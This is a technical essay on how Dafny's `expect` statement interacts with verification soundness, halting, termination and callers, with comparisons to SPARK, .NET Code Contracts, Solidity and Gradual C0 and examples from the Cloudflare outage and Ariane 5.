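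wp(check P, Q, H) = (P ⇒ Q) ∧ (¬P ⇒ H)

The left half covers runs that pass the check and the right half covers runs that fail it.

With H = true, nothing is required of a halted run. The right half becomes ¬P ⇒ true, which is always true, and the rule for `expect` remains:

wp(check P, Q, true) = P ⇒ Q

With H = false, no halted run is acceptable, because no state makes false true. The right half becomes ¬P ⇒ false, which is another way of writing P. The result is the rule for `assert`:

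wp(check P, Q, false) = (P ⇒ Q) ∧ P = P ∧ Q

An assertion is therefore a check that the verifier has proved can never fail.

The other rules need only small changes. An assignment cannot halt, so its formula does not involve H. In a sequence, either part may halt, so H applies to both:

wp(S; T, Q, H) = wp(S, wp(T, Q, H), H)

An `if` likewise passes H to both branches. The earlier proof extends to show that if wp(S, Q, H) is true when S starts, then Q is true if S ends normally and H is true if S halts. When a check fails, ¬P is true, so H follows from the right half of the check's formula. Testing P does not change the state, so H is still true when the program halts.

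Specification languages for programs with exceptions often have separate postconditions for normal returns and for exceptions. An exception interrupts a method and passes control up through its callers until some code catches it. In the Java Modeling Language, which adds contracts to Java, `ensures` gives the condition that holds after a normal return, and `signals` gives the exceptional postcondition, which holds if the method ends with an exception. H is the corresponding condition for a halt.

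### The compiled program must contain the right test

The proof assumes that `expect` tests P at run time. If a compiler left the test out, `expect` would behave like `assume`. Some languages let programmers switch such checks off, which has the same effect. A mistranslated test could also let wrong results through. If a compiler turned `expect 0 < y` into a test of 0 ≤ y, `Spread(10, 0)` would pass the check and return 10 and 10, although the postcondition requires 10 to lie strictly between the results.

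The theorem applies to the Dafny source, and holds for the compiled program only if the compiler translated the source correctly. Dafny's standard compilers have not been proved correct, and the bugs that Irfan and colleagues found in Dafny's tools with XDsmith show that mistranslation is a practical concern. Fedchin and colleagues note that verifying a compiler from end to end has taken years of manual work for other languages, and Dafny has several compilers.

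### The test must use the same values as the proof

The proof relies on P being true in the state that the following code uses. This can fail when a condition calls an external function:

```dafny
function {:extern} Sensor(): int

method Read() returns (r: int)
  ensures r < 100
{
  expect Sensor() < 100;
  r := Sensor();
}
```

In Dafny, a function must give the same result for the same inputs, unless it reads data that has changed in between. `Sensor` takes no inputs and reads no such data, so the verifier assumes both calls return the same number and accepts `Read`. If the external code reads a thermometer, it might return 97 for the test and 103 a moment later, in which case the check passes and `Read` returns 103.

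The dafny-lang community lists forgetting this rule among the common mistakes in declaring external functions. The remedy is to declare `Sensor` as a method, since a method may give a different result each time. Dafny does not allow a method call inside a condition, so the programmer has to store the reading first and test the stored value:

```dafny
r := Sensor();
expect r < 100;
```

Other threads can cause the same problem. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others, and two threads may use the same object. Suppose a purse contains 10 coins:

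```dafny
class Purse {
  var coins: int

  method Spend(n: int)
    modifies this
    ensures 0 <= coins
  {
    expect n <= coins;
    coins := coins - n;
  }
}
```

If a program calls `Spend(7)` twice in a row, the first call leaves 3 coins and the second halts the program. But if two C# threads call it at the same time, both may test the condition while the purse still contains 10 coins. Both tests then pass, and the two subtractions can leave −4 coins.

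The proof is correct for one thread at a time, because Dafny is a sequential language. Programmers can mark a method `{:concurrent}` if outside code may run it in several threads. Dafny then forbids the method from reading or writing shared mutable data, so it would reject `Spend` with this mark. Programmers who know that sharing is safe can lift the restriction with `{:assume_concurrent}`, but this is another unchecked assumption.

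### The test must not be in ghost code

Dafny rejects `expect` in ghost code because the compiler removes ghost code. The following lemma shows what would go wrong if Dafny allowed it:

```dafny
lemma Positive(y: int)
  ensures 0 < y
{
  expect 0 < y;  // Dafny reports an error here
}
```

If the lemma verified, `Spread` could omit both its precondition and its own check. Its body would call `Positive(y)`, and the verifier would conclude that y is positive. But the compiler would remove the call and the test inside it, so `Spread(10, -2)` would return 12 and 8 again.

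Functions are a less clear case. The body of a Dafny function is an expression, and the manual's list of statements that may precede an expression includes `expect`, with the example `expect x != 0; 10/x`. By the grammar, then, an `expect` can appear inside a function. The dafny-lang community does not specify there whether the compiled program tests the condition. The following function would reveal the answer for a particular version of Dafny, if that version accepts it:

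```dafny
function Pos(x: int): (r: int)
  ensures 0 < r
{
  expect 0 < x; x
}
```

If the compiler keeps the test, `Pos(-2)` halts. If the compiler drops it, the call returns −2 and contradicts the postcondition.

Even a compiled test would not be enough to make such a function safe, because programmers also use functions in specifications and lemmas, which never run. If the verifier treated this `expect` like one in a method, a programmer could write a lemma about `Pos(-2)`, whose value would be −2 according to the body but positive according to the postcondition. The programmer could prove anything from that contradiction, and no test would run to prevent it. It is safer to put the `expect` in the method that calls the function, where the compiled program can test the argument before using it.

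### Failure must end everything that relied on the check

The dafny-lang community's definition of `expect` requires execution to halt immediately when the condition fails, but it does not specify how the compiler should do this. In the C# code that Fedchin and colleagues show, the program throws an exception. An uncaught exception ends the program, but C# code can catch it and continue.

A halt does not end the whole process under `dafny test`. The command generates a main method that calls each test in turn and must regain control when one of them halts. Calling code can intercept exceptions in Java and JavaScript, and panics in Go, in much the same way. A programmer who calls compiled Dafny code from another language should therefore not count on a failed check to shut the program down.

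Dafny code cannot catch a halt. Dafny's equivalent of an exception is the failure value that the `:-` statement passes on. The dafny-lang community points out that ordinary exceptions pass through methods that make no provision for them, whereas a failure value moves up only if each caller returns it explicitly. In C#, a halt behaves like an ordinary exception. It ends every Dafny method it passes through, including those whose contracts do not mention failure, and only code written in C# can stop it.

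Such mixed programs are common. The *DafnyRuntime 4.11.0* page on NuGet, the main package catalogue for .NET, lists an AWS encryption library that converts between Dafny-generated code and native .NET code.

Catching a halt is harmless if nothing from the failed computation remains. If a C# program calls `Spread(10, -2)` and catches the exception, it never receives values for `low` and `high`, so it has no wrong results to use. The same is usually true under `dafny test`, because a test takes no inputs and normally creates the objects it needs. Catching a halt can do harm if the method was changing an object that its caller still holds.

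### A halt halfway through an update

The following class records how a customer's money is divided between two accounts. The predicate `Valid` is true when the two balances add up to a fixed total.

```dafny
class Accounts {
  var checking: int
  var savings: int
  const total: int

  constructor(c: int, s: int)
    ensures Valid()
  {
    checking := c;
    savings := s;
    total := c + s;
  }

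  ghost predicate Valid()
    reads this
  {
    checking + savings == total
  }

  method Move(amount: int)
    requires Valid()
    modifies this
    ensures Valid()
  {
    checking := checking - amount;
    expect 0 <= checking, "not enough money";
    savings := savings + amount;
  }

  method Sum() returns (s: int)
    requires Valid()
    ensures s == total
  {
    s := checking + savings;
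  }
}
```

Dafny accepts the whole class. When `Move` returns normally, it has subtracted the amount from one balance and added it to the other, so their sum is unchanged.

A C# program now creates an object with 100 in checking and 50 in savings, and tries to move 120:

```csharp
var accounts = new Accounts();
accounts.__ctor(100, 50);
try {
  accounts.Move(120);
} catch (Exception) {
  Console.WriteLine("Transfer refused");
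}
var sum = accounts.Sum();
```

| Moment | checking | savings | Sum of balances | `Valid()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before `Move(120)` | 100 | 50 | 150 | true |
| after the subtraction | −20 | 50 | 30 | false |
| after C# catches the exception | −20 | 50 | 30 | false |

The exception skips the line that would have added 120 to savings and does not undo the subtraction. `Sum` then returns 30 instead of the total of 150 that its postcondition specifies.

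This does not contradict the theorem. `Move` did not return normally, so its postcondition never applied, and `Sum` was called when its precondition was false. But the C# programmer called `Move` correctly and never touched the balances directly. The mistake was using the object again after a halt, and the compiled program has no check for this because `Valid` is ghost code.

If all the callers of `Move` had been Dafny code, the damaged object would not matter, because the halt would have stopped all the code that could use it.

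### Proving that a halt leaves the object valid

The rule with two postconditions can find this fault before the program runs. The programmer needs `Valid()` to be true after a halt as well as after a normal return, so both Q and H are `Valid()`. Write c and s for the two balances, t for the total and a for the amount. Working backwards through `Move`, the formula before the check is

(0 ≤ c ⇒ c + s + a = t) ∧ (c < 0 ⇒ c + s = t)

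Before the first assignment, with c − a in place of c, it becomes

(a ≤ c ⇒ c + s = t) ∧ (c < a ⇒ c − a + s = t)

The left half is true because the precondition is c + s = t. The right half fails whenever c < a, unless a is 0. With the values from the example, the right half would require 100 − 120 + 50 to equal 150.

The remedy is to make the check before changing anything:

```dafny
expect amount <= checking, "not enough money";
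checking := checking - amount;
savings := savings + amount;
```

The formula for the new body is

(a ≤ c ⇒ c + s = t) ∧ (c < a ⇒ c + s = t)

and both halves follow from the precondition. `Move(120)` still halts, but the balances remain 100 and 50, so a later call to `Sum` returns 150.

Dafny's contracts have no clause for H, and its ordinary proof accepts both versions of `Move`. A programmer can still obtain the stronger rule for a single check by putting an assertion in front of it:

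```dafny
assert checking < 0 ==> Valid();
expect 0 <= checking, "not enough money";
```

In general, the two statements give

wp(assert ¬P ⇒ H; expect P, Q) = (¬P ⇒ H) ∧ (P ⇒ Q)

which is the rule for `check P`. In the original `Move`, Dafny would report that it cannot prove the assertion.

This technique works for each `expect` that the programmer can see, but a method may also halt inside another method it calls. If `Move` called the wrapper `Random'` between its two assignments, perhaps to generate a transaction number, a bad result from the external generator could halt the program there and leave the balances inconsistent. The contract of `Random'` does not specify that it may halt. To protect the object, the programmer would have to make such calls before the first assignment or after the last. Otherwise, the C# code should discard the object whenever it catches a halt.

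## How a failing check lets a program verify without giving a correct result

The soundness theorem for `expect` covers only runs that return normally. A method can therefore verify against a strong postcondition even if a failing `expect` halts it on most or all inputs.

### A sorting method that never sorts

A sorting method takes a sequence and returns the same elements in ascending order. This one has a suitable contract and a body of one statement:

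```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  expect false;
}
```

The first postcondition requires that no element is larger than a later one. In the second, `multiset` counts how often each value occurs, so the method must not drop, add or change any elements. Without the second postcondition, a method that always returned an empty sequence would satisfy the contract.

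Write Post for the two postconditions together. The method has no precondition, so the verification condition is

true ⇒ (false ⇒ Post)

As with `assume false`, the inner implication is true whatever Post is, because its left side is false. Z3 can prove it without any facts about sequences or ordering. The proof would succeed even if Post were impossible to satisfy, for example if it required `b` to have both exactly one element and exactly two.

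The proof is vacuous, since no run reaches the end of the method. Even the missing assignment to `b` causes no error. Dafny normally requires a method to assign its result before returning, but the verifier checks this at the end of the body, where it has already assumed `false`.

When the compiled program runs, `Sort([3, 1, 2])` halts with an error. So do `Sort([1, 2, 3])` and `Sort([])`, although returning the input unchanged would have been correct for both. According to Dafny's user guide, the error message goes to standard output, as does text from `print`.

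### A square root method that answers one input in a hundred

The body of `Sort` obviously does nothing. The next method looks more like the work of a cautious programmer. The integer square root of n is the largest whole number whose square is at most n, so the integer square root of 20 is 4.

```dafny
method Root(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := 0;
  expect r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1), "wrong root";
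}
```

The `expect` has the same condition as the postcondition. Call this condition P. Working backwards, the goal P becomes P ⇒ P before the `expect`. The assignment then replaces r with 0:

(0 ≤ n < 1) ⇒ (0 ≤ n < 1)

This is true for every n, so `Root` verifies. At run time, `Root(0)` correctly returns 0. For any other input, the condition 0 ≤ n < 1 is false, and the program halts with the message "wrong root".

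If the programmer changes the assignment to `r := 3`, the method still verifies, and it now returns a result for the seven inputs from 9 to 15. In general, `r := k` works for the 2k + 1 inputs from k² to (k + 1)² − 1. The best constant for inputs below 100 is 9, which works for the nineteen inputs from 81 to 99. With `r := 10`, the method doesn't return a result for any input below 100.

The verifier accepts all these constants because it never uses the value of r. For any code S in front of the check,

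wp(S; expect P, P) = wp(S, P ⇒ P) = wp(S, true)

The verifier then only has to prove the obligations inside S, such as that S never divides by zero and that every loop ends. The proof does not otherwise depend on how S computes the root.

This proof succeeds because the `expect` lets the verifier assume exactly what it has to prove. Unlike the proof of `Sort`, it is not vacuous, because the assumption is consistent and the run with n = 0 reaches the end of the method.

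### Checks that always fail, sometimes fail or never fail

A correct method can end with the same check. This body tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the next number would be too large:

```dafny
r := 0;
while (r + 1) * (r + 1) <= n
  decreases n - (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  r := r + 1;
}
expect r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1), "wrong root";
```

Here the check never fails. The programmer could prove this by adding the invariant `r * r <= n` to the loop and changing the `expect` to an `assert`. With the `expect`, the method verifies without the invariant.

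Now suppose the programmer types `<` instead of `<=` in the loop condition. For n = 9 the loop stops at r = 2, because 3 × 3 is not less than 9. The check then fails, because 9 is not less than 3 × 3 either. The same happens for every square number except 0, while all other inputs still get the right answer. All of the following bodies verify against the contract of `Root`:

| Body of `Root` | Inputs from 0 to 99 that it answers | The check |
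|---|---|---|
| `expect false` | none | always fails |
| `r := 3`, then the check | 7 | fails on some inputs |
| loop with `<`, then the check | 91 | fails on some inputs |
| loop with `<=`, then the check | 100 | never fails |

The mistake in the third row is the hardest to find by running the program. Only 999 of the inputs from 0 to 999,999 cause a halt, so a test with one random input from that range has about a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

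The verifier uses the formula P ⇒ Q for the `expect` in every row, but an assertion placed just before the check could distinguish them. If Dafny can prove `assert P` there, the check never fails, and if it can prove `assert !P`, no run gets past the check. For `r := 3` it can prove neither, since n = 20 is a counterexample to the first and n = 9 to the second. But Dafny may also fail to prove a true assertion because the proof is too hard, so errors on both assertions do not show that the check sometimes fails.

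Some checks depend on more than the method's input. In the wrapper `Random'`, for example, when the input is 6, the external generator might return a suitable number on one call and 9 on the next, so the check can pass the first time and halt the program the second time.

### An early check and a late check

The programmer can also get the seven answers from 9 to 15 by testing the input first:

```dafny
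expect 9 <= n <= 15;
r := 3;
```

The verification condition is

9 ≤ n ≤ 15 ⇒ 9 ≤ n < 16

This is easy to prove, but it depends on the value of r. If the programmer writes `r := 4` after the early check, the right side becomes 16 ≤ n < 25 and Dafny reports an error. With the check at the end, `r := 4` verifies, and the method returns an answer for inputs from 16 to 24 instead. So an early check narrows the inputs for which the verifier must prove the answer correct, but with a late check of the whole postcondition, the verifier need not prove anything about the answer.

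An early check can also hide other mistakes. Suppose `Root` began with `expect n < 0`. This assumption contradicts the type of `n`, which excludes negative numbers, so all the code after it verifies vacuously, even a division by zero or an out-of-range array access. A late check can't hide such errors in the code before it, because an assumption doesn't affect earlier proof obligations.

A late check lets correct answers through and stops wrong ones, however the program found them. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes how this can be applied to compilers. The paper is part of the work on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In this approach, an ordinary, unverified compiler translates a program, and a second program, the validator, compares the translation with the source. If the validator cannot show that they agree, the programmer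 gets an error message instead of the translation. Leroy shows that if the validator is verified, the combination gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, and a validator may be much smaller and simpler to verify.

An `expect` statement can keep a program from returning an incorrect result, but the code before it determines how often the result is correct. For example, a version of `Sort` could copy its input into `b` and then use `expect` to check that `b` is in order. It would verify, but it would return a result only when the input was already sorted. For three different numbers, only one of the six possible arrangements is sorted, and for ten, only one of 3,628,800 is.

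A check may also reject correct answers. No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same way, so Leroy's validators have to reject any translation they cannot confirm preserves the program's behavior. The check in `Root` rejects only wrong answers, because a few multiplications and comparisons determine whether r is the right root.

Checking the answer takes time too, and the amount depends on the check. Comparing every pair of elements in a sorted sequence of 10,000 takes about 50 million comparisons. Comparing only neighboring elements takes 9,999, but the verifier would then have to prove that a sequence whose neighbors are in order is sorted throughout.

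### The effect on callers

A caller's proof is the same whether or not the method it calls ever returns. This method computes how many tiles are left over after someone arranges n tiles in the largest possible square:

```dafny
method Leftover(n: nat) returns (d: nat)
  ensures d <= n
{
  var r := Root(n);
  d := n - r * r;
}
```

Dafny needs to show that d is not negative, as its type requires, and that d is at most n. From the contract of `Root` it gets

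for all r ≥ 0: (r² ≤ n < (r + 1)² ⇒ 0 ≤ n − r² ≤ n)

This formula is true, and it does not include the body of `Root`. If `Root` uses the correct loop, `Leftover(20)` returns 4. If we replace the loop with `expect false`, `Leftover` still verifies with the same formula, but every call halts before the subtraction.

The programmer cannot use the contract of `Root` to warn callers that it may halt. The dafny-lang community lists five kinds of clause that a method's specification may contain (`requires`, `ensures`, `modifies`, `reads` and `decreases`), and none of them describes halting. A single failing check in `Root` can stop `Leftover` and any direct or indirect callers it has, with no sign of this in their headers.

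The dafny-lang community points out that a verified body in effect shows that the specification is feasible, meaning that some code can satisfy it. This no longer follows when the body uses `expect`. If `Root` also had the postcondition `r < 0`, no result of type `nat` could satisfy the contract, yet the body `expect false` would verify. The verifier would still be sound, as it is with `Never`, but the programmer might not notice that the contract was impossible to satisfy.

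### Termination without a guarantee of a result

Dafny requires a proof that a method's loops and recursion end, unless the method is marked `decreases *`. It requires no proof or marking for an `expect` that might fail, even though a failed `expect` also keeps the method from returning.

A programmer can exploit the difference to avoid a difficult termination proof. The following method starts from n, repeatedly halves an even number or replaces an odd number m with 3m + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this process reaches 1 from every positive n.

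```dafny
method Steps(n: int) returns (s: nat)
  requires 0 < n
{
  var m, fuel := n, 100;
  s := 0;
  while m != 1
    decreases fuel
  {
    expect 0 < fuel, "step limit reached";
    fuel := fuel - 1;
    m := if m % 2 == 0 then m / 2 else 3 * m + 1;
    s := s + 1;
  }
}
```

The variable `fuel` drops by one on each pass, and the `expect` keeps it from going below zero, so Dafny accepts the termination proof without any fact about the Collatz conjecture. `Steps(6)` passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1, and returns 8. The number 27 needs 111 steps, so `Steps(27)` fails the `expect` and halts on pass 101.

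Without `fuel` and the check, the programmer would have to write `decreases *`, and `Steps(27)` would then return 111. The version with `fuel` has the stronger termination guarantee but returns answers for fewer inputs.

*Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (2022) gives a common textbook equation: partial correctness plus termination equals total correctness. This is right if termination means returning normally. But Dafny's termination proof shows only that loops and recursion end, and a halt also ends them. Proving the postcondition and termination in Dafny therefore does not establish total correctness, which requires a guarantee that the method returns.

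*Modular Verification of Recursive Programs* (2009) describes a program by the set of outcomes it can have from the permitted starting states. For total correctness, this set includes a special symbol, ⊥, if some run continues forever. The program is totally correct if every outcome in the set is a state in which the postcondition is true. Since ⊥ is not such a state, a program with even one endless run is not totally correct. One could treat `expect` the same way by adding a second symbol for runs halted by a failed check. Dafny's termination proof excludes ⊥ but does not exclude this second symbol.

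Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) is an old precedent for treating the two cases differently. Hoare noted that a program may fail to finish because of an infinite loop or because it hits a limit of the computer, such as its memory size. He suggested proving that loops end, but otherwise proving only what holds if the program finishes, and relying on the computer to warn when it has to abandon a run.

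Dafny's `expect` fits this advice in one respect, since a failed check prints a message while an infinite loop may give no sign of failure. But Hoare left limits out of the proof because they depend on the particular computer. The check in `Root` depends only on the program, and the programmer can work out from the source code exactly when it will fail.

### Whether this is a defect in the verifier

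A critic of Dafny could use `Sort` to argue that the verifier is defective:

1. A verifier should accept a method only if the method does what its contract specifies on every permitted input.
2. The contract of `Sort` specifies that a caller who passes in a sequence gets a sorted one back.
3. `Sort` never gives anything back.
4. Dafny accepts `Sort`.
5. So Dafny accepts a method that it should reject.

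The critic can point out that Dafny's treatment of loops supports this reading of the contract. If `ensures` applied only to calls that return, a sorting method that looped forever would satisfy it too, but Dafny rejects such a method by default.

Dafny's `audit` command, which lists places where a proof may guarantee less than it seems to, has the same inconsistency. According to Dafny's user guide, `decreases *` cannot make a proof unsound, but the command reports it anyway because programmers should know about any method that may not terminate. The guide's list of reported items does not include `expect`, and the guide recommends `expect` as an improvement on `assume`.

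A defender of the verifier can reply with a different argument:

1. A verifier is sound if every claim it proves is true of every actual run.
2. Dafny claims that `Sort` contains no endless loop or recursion, and that if a call returns normally, its result is sorted and has the same elements as the input.
3. `Sort` contains no loop or recursion at all, and no call to it returns normally.
4. So both of Dafny's claims are true, and the verifier has done what it should.

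Leroy takes the same position on compilers, defining a compiler as verified if it either reports an error or produces correct code. By this definition, a compiler that reports an error for every program is "indeed verified, although useless". The proof ensures that the compiler never silently produces wrong code. Whether it can compile the programs people care about is a matter of quality, which developers can test. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, still state CompCert's guarantee on the condition that compilation succeeds.

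The comparison has a weakness. A compiler reports its error to a programmer who is still building the software and can change it, but an `expect` may first fail years later, while someone who can't change the software is running it.

The defender also points out that if Dafny required a proof that no check can fail, every `expect` would become an `assert`. Programmers could no longer write the wrapper `Random'`, since nobody can prove in Dafny what an external generator will return. They would have to go back to trusting the generator without a check, which is worse.

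The closest published criticism concerns endless recursion. In *Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination*, Furniss (2022) calls three verifiers unsound: Gobra for Go, KeY for Java, and Dafny. The Gobra example starts with a function much like `Never`, with the postcondition `false`. Furniss accepts that this is sound under partial correctness. But when the program calls the function only to set a ghost variable, the compiler removes the call while the verifier still assumes `false` after it. Furniss then gets Gobra to accept a function that is specified to return 0 but returns 1.

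Dafny 3.8.0 detected direct recursion, so Furniss had to hide the recursion in an object that stores a function and passes itself to that function.

These programs return results that contradict their contracts, which `Sort` and `Root` never do. Furniss's trick also doesn't work with `expect`, since Dafny does not allow the statement in ghost code. The paper therefore supports the defender's view of where unsoundness begins, even though its author criticizes these verifiers.

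The two arguments give the contract of `Sort` different meanings. Dafny's manual states that a false `expect` halts the program, so the verifier's guarantee can only cover calls that return, and on that reading the verifier is sound. But this does not answer the complaint about inconsistency, because Dafny could keep `expect` as it is and still require a mark in the header of any method that may halt, as it does for methods that may run forever. Without such a mark, someone who reads only the contract of `Root` cannot tell the correct loop from `r := 0`.

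### When a halt is better than a wrong answer, and when it is worse

How much the missing guarantee matters in practice depends on what happens after a halt. The defender's best examples come from software in which a wrong value can do damage long before anyone notices. In C++, a program that reads or writes beyond the end of an array may carry on with corrupted data, and attackers can exploit this. Google (2024) describes using a C++ standard library with added runtime checks, such as one that tests whether every access to a vector (a resizable array) stays within its bounds.

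The checks exposed bugs that had been in Google's code for more than ten years. The rate of segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by invalid memory accesses, fell by 30% across Google's production systems, but only because programmers investigated the failed checks and fixed the bugs.

An outage at the internet company Cloudflare shows both outcomes from the same bad input. Cloudflare scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The scoring system reads a file of about 60 features, the traits it uses to calculate the score, and accepts at most 200 features. On November 18, 2025, a database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit.

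Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two versions reacted differently. The new version, written in Rust, checked the limit and then called `unwrap`, which stops execution if the previous step reported an error, much like Dafny's `:- expect`. Visitors to the affected websites got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

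In this case the wrong answer did less harm. About an hour and a half into the outage, Cloudflare's engineers switched two important services to an earlier version of the software, which had the same problem but with smaller effects. A score of zero was tolerable because many customers ignored it, but a wrong answer from a password check would not have been.

The critic's best example is a machine that cannot safely stop. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains the loss of a European rocket about 40 seconds into its first flight. Two identical units, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software failed to convert a floating-point number to an integer. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so both did.

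The designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, for which shutting down one unit and switching to the other makes sense. But both units ran the same software and failed in the same way. The faulty calculation belonged to a function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. A proof that covered only normal returns would not have prevented the loss, because every value the units returned before the shutdown could have satisfied its postcondition.

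## How other languages treat checked conditions, and stricter ways to handle failure

Dafny accepts a method that may halt at a failed `expect`, even if the method's header doesn't mention this. Some other verifiers also assume that a runtime check's condition holds. Others require a proof that the check cannot fail, or allow it to fail if the contract lists the inputs for which the program stops.

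### SPARK: a test that is off by default

SPARK is a subset of the Ada language, designed for verification, and GNATprove is its verifier. SPARK's `pragma Assume` resembles `expect`. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, GNATprove relies on the condition without proving it, and the running program raises an exception if the condition is false. But the compiler includes this test only if the programmer turns on assertions, which are off by default.

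The compiler switch `-gnata` turns on assertions for the whole program. Programmers can also set a policy for a single kind of assertion, and `pragma Assume` has its own policy name, according to GCC's *Pragma Assume*.

| Policy | Does GNATprove use the condition? | Does the program test it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Check` | yes | yes | checked assumption |
| `Ignore` | yes | no | unchecked assumption |
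| `Disable` | no | no | no assumption |

Under `Ignore`, which matches the default, execution can continue past the statement when the condition is false, so the soundness argument for `expect` fails for the same reason it does for Dafny's `assume`. `Disable` is sound because GNATprove stops using the condition too, but a proof that needs the condition then fails. AdaCore recommends `Disable` only for assertions that a particular build cannot compile.

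This procedure, adapted from AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, counts clock ticks:

```ada
procedure Next_Tick is
begin
   pragma Assume (Clock_Ticks < Natural'Last, "restarts long before this");
   Clock_Ticks := Clock_Ticks + 1;
end Next_Tick;
```

`Natural'Last` is the largest number the counter can hold, typically 2,147,483,647. GNATprove uses the assumption to prove that the addition cannot overflow. If the counter goes up every millisecond, it reaches the limit after about 25 days. The program then halts at the `pragma Assume` if it was compiled with assertions. Otherwise, it runs without checking the condition that the proof depends on.

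The text in quotation marks is a justification for human reviewers. AdaCore warns that these assumptions can easily introduce errors into a proof, partly because GNATprove may use one assumption to prove several checks. For a single false alarm, AdaCore generally recommends an annotation that dismisses only that message. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* requires peer review of every such justification.

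### .NET: a test that depends on the build

.NET, the platform on which C# programs run, has a library method called `Contract.Assume`. Microsoft's *Contract.Assume Method* explains that it instructs analysis tools to assume a condition even if they cannot prove it. At run time it tests the condition, just as `Contract.Assert` does.

Because of how `Contract.Assume` is declared, the compiler keeps calls to it only if the build defines the symbol `DEBUG` or `CONTRACTS_FULL`. Developers usually define `DEBUG` while they are working on a program and leave it out of the version they release, so the assumption is checked during development but not when customers run the program.

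Proof and testing are also separate steps for the other contracts in this library. Microsoft's *Code Contracts* lists `cccheck`, which tries to prove contracts before the program runs, and `ccrewrite`, which generates runtime checks from them. A team can use `cccheck` without `ccrewrite`. Microsoft (2009) describes contracts without `ccrewrite` as simply documentation.

### Solidity: a test that undoes the work

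Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and are unrelated to method contracts. Its compiler includes a verifier called the SMTChecker. According to Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the verifier assumes the condition in a `require` statement and tries to prove the condition in an `assert` statement.

The test in a Solidity `require` is ordinary program code. *Expressions and Control Structures* describes `require(c, "message")` as equivalent to `if (!c) revert("message")`, so the test does not depend on a debugging option, unlike the checks in SPARK and .NET.

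A failed `require` also undoes every change that the current call has made. In Solidity, the halted transfer in `Accounts` would therefore have left the balances at 100 and 50 instead of damaging the object. An outside caller can still catch the failure and continue, but no half-finished update remains.

Solidity's tutorial on the SMTChecker has an example in which `require` removes a warning. This version is slightly shortened:

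```solidity
function sum() public view returns (uint) {
    require(x < type(uint128).max);
    require(y < type(uint128).max);
    return x + y;
}
```

Here x and y are stored numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. Without the two `require` lines, the SMTChecker warns that the addition can overflow, for example if x is 1 and y is 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The `require` lines remove the warning by requiring both numbers to be smaller than 2¹²⁸ − 1.

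But since version 0.8.0, Solidity has stopped overflowing additions anyway, unless the programmer marks them `unchecked`. Without the `require` lines, the function returns a correct sum for just over half of all possible pairs of x and y. With them, it returns a sum for about one pair in 2²⁵⁶. The loss may not matter if the program only handles much smaller numbers, but the programmer can't learn anything about it from the absence of a warning.

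### Gradual verification: the tool inserts the tests

In gradual verification, the tool adds assumptions automatically and inserts a runtime test for them, whereas in the languages above the programmer chooses what to assume. *Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) describes such a tool for C0, a safe subset of C for teaching. Programmers can write `?` in a specification to mark it as incomplete. If a proof needs a fact that is missing from such a specification, Gradual C0 assumes the fact and adds a runtime check, provided that the fact does not contradict the information the tool already has.

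One Gradual C0 example inserts a number at the end of a linked list, in which each item points to the next. The contract requires that the list have no cycles before or after the insertion. A complete proof takes 27 lines of loop invariants, lemmas and other proof steps, compared with 18 lines for the program and its contract. A programmer who writes `?` as the loop invariant can omit all 27 lines. Gradual C0 then proves that the resulting list exists and that the new item is safe to write to. It checks the rest at run time, and these checks take longer for longer lists.

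DiVincenzo and colleagues compared this approach with checking every specification at run time. On programs for four common data structures, Gradual C0 reduced the extra running time by 11% to 34% on average.

The rule against contradictions would catch some of the faulty versions of `Root`, the integer square root method. Suppose its precondition is `?`. If the body sets r to −1, the postcondition requires 1 ≤ n < 0, which no number satisfies, so the tool reports an error. If the body sets r to 0, the postcondition requires 0 ≤ n < 1, which is possible, so the tool inserts a test instead. The program then returns an answer only for n = 0, as the Dafny version did.

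C0 also has an `assert` statement, which Gradual C0 leaves in the program as a runtime test. The verifier neither proves the condition nor uses it afterwards, so to prove a goal Q after the statement, it must prove Q before it. This is sound, but unlike `expect`, the statement doesn't help the proof.

### What the soundness proof for Gradual C0 guarantees

*Sound Gradual Verification with Symbolic Execution* (Zimmerman, DiVincenzo and Aldrich, 2023) proves a formal model of Gradual C0 sound. It first defines a strict way of running a program, which tests every specification and gets stuck if one is false. Gradual C0 leaves out the tests it classifies as unnecessary, so the proof has to show that none of the omitted tests could have failed.

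The proof has two parts:

- **Progress:** If the inserted checks for the next statement pass, the strict execution can carry out that statement.
- **Preservation:** The state after that statement is again one that the verifier's analysis covers.

Applying the two parts to each statement in turn shows that a run can get stuck only at an inserted check. If all these checks pass, every specification that the run reaches is true. A call may still run forever, so the result is a form of partial correctness, like the theorem for `expect`.

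While working on the proof, Zimmerman and colleagues found that the Gradual C0 tool itself was unsound. In their example, a method creates an object containing 0, calls a second method that changes the 0 to 1, and returns the object's content. The first method's contract specifies a result of 0, but Gradual C0 accepted the method without inserting a check on the result.

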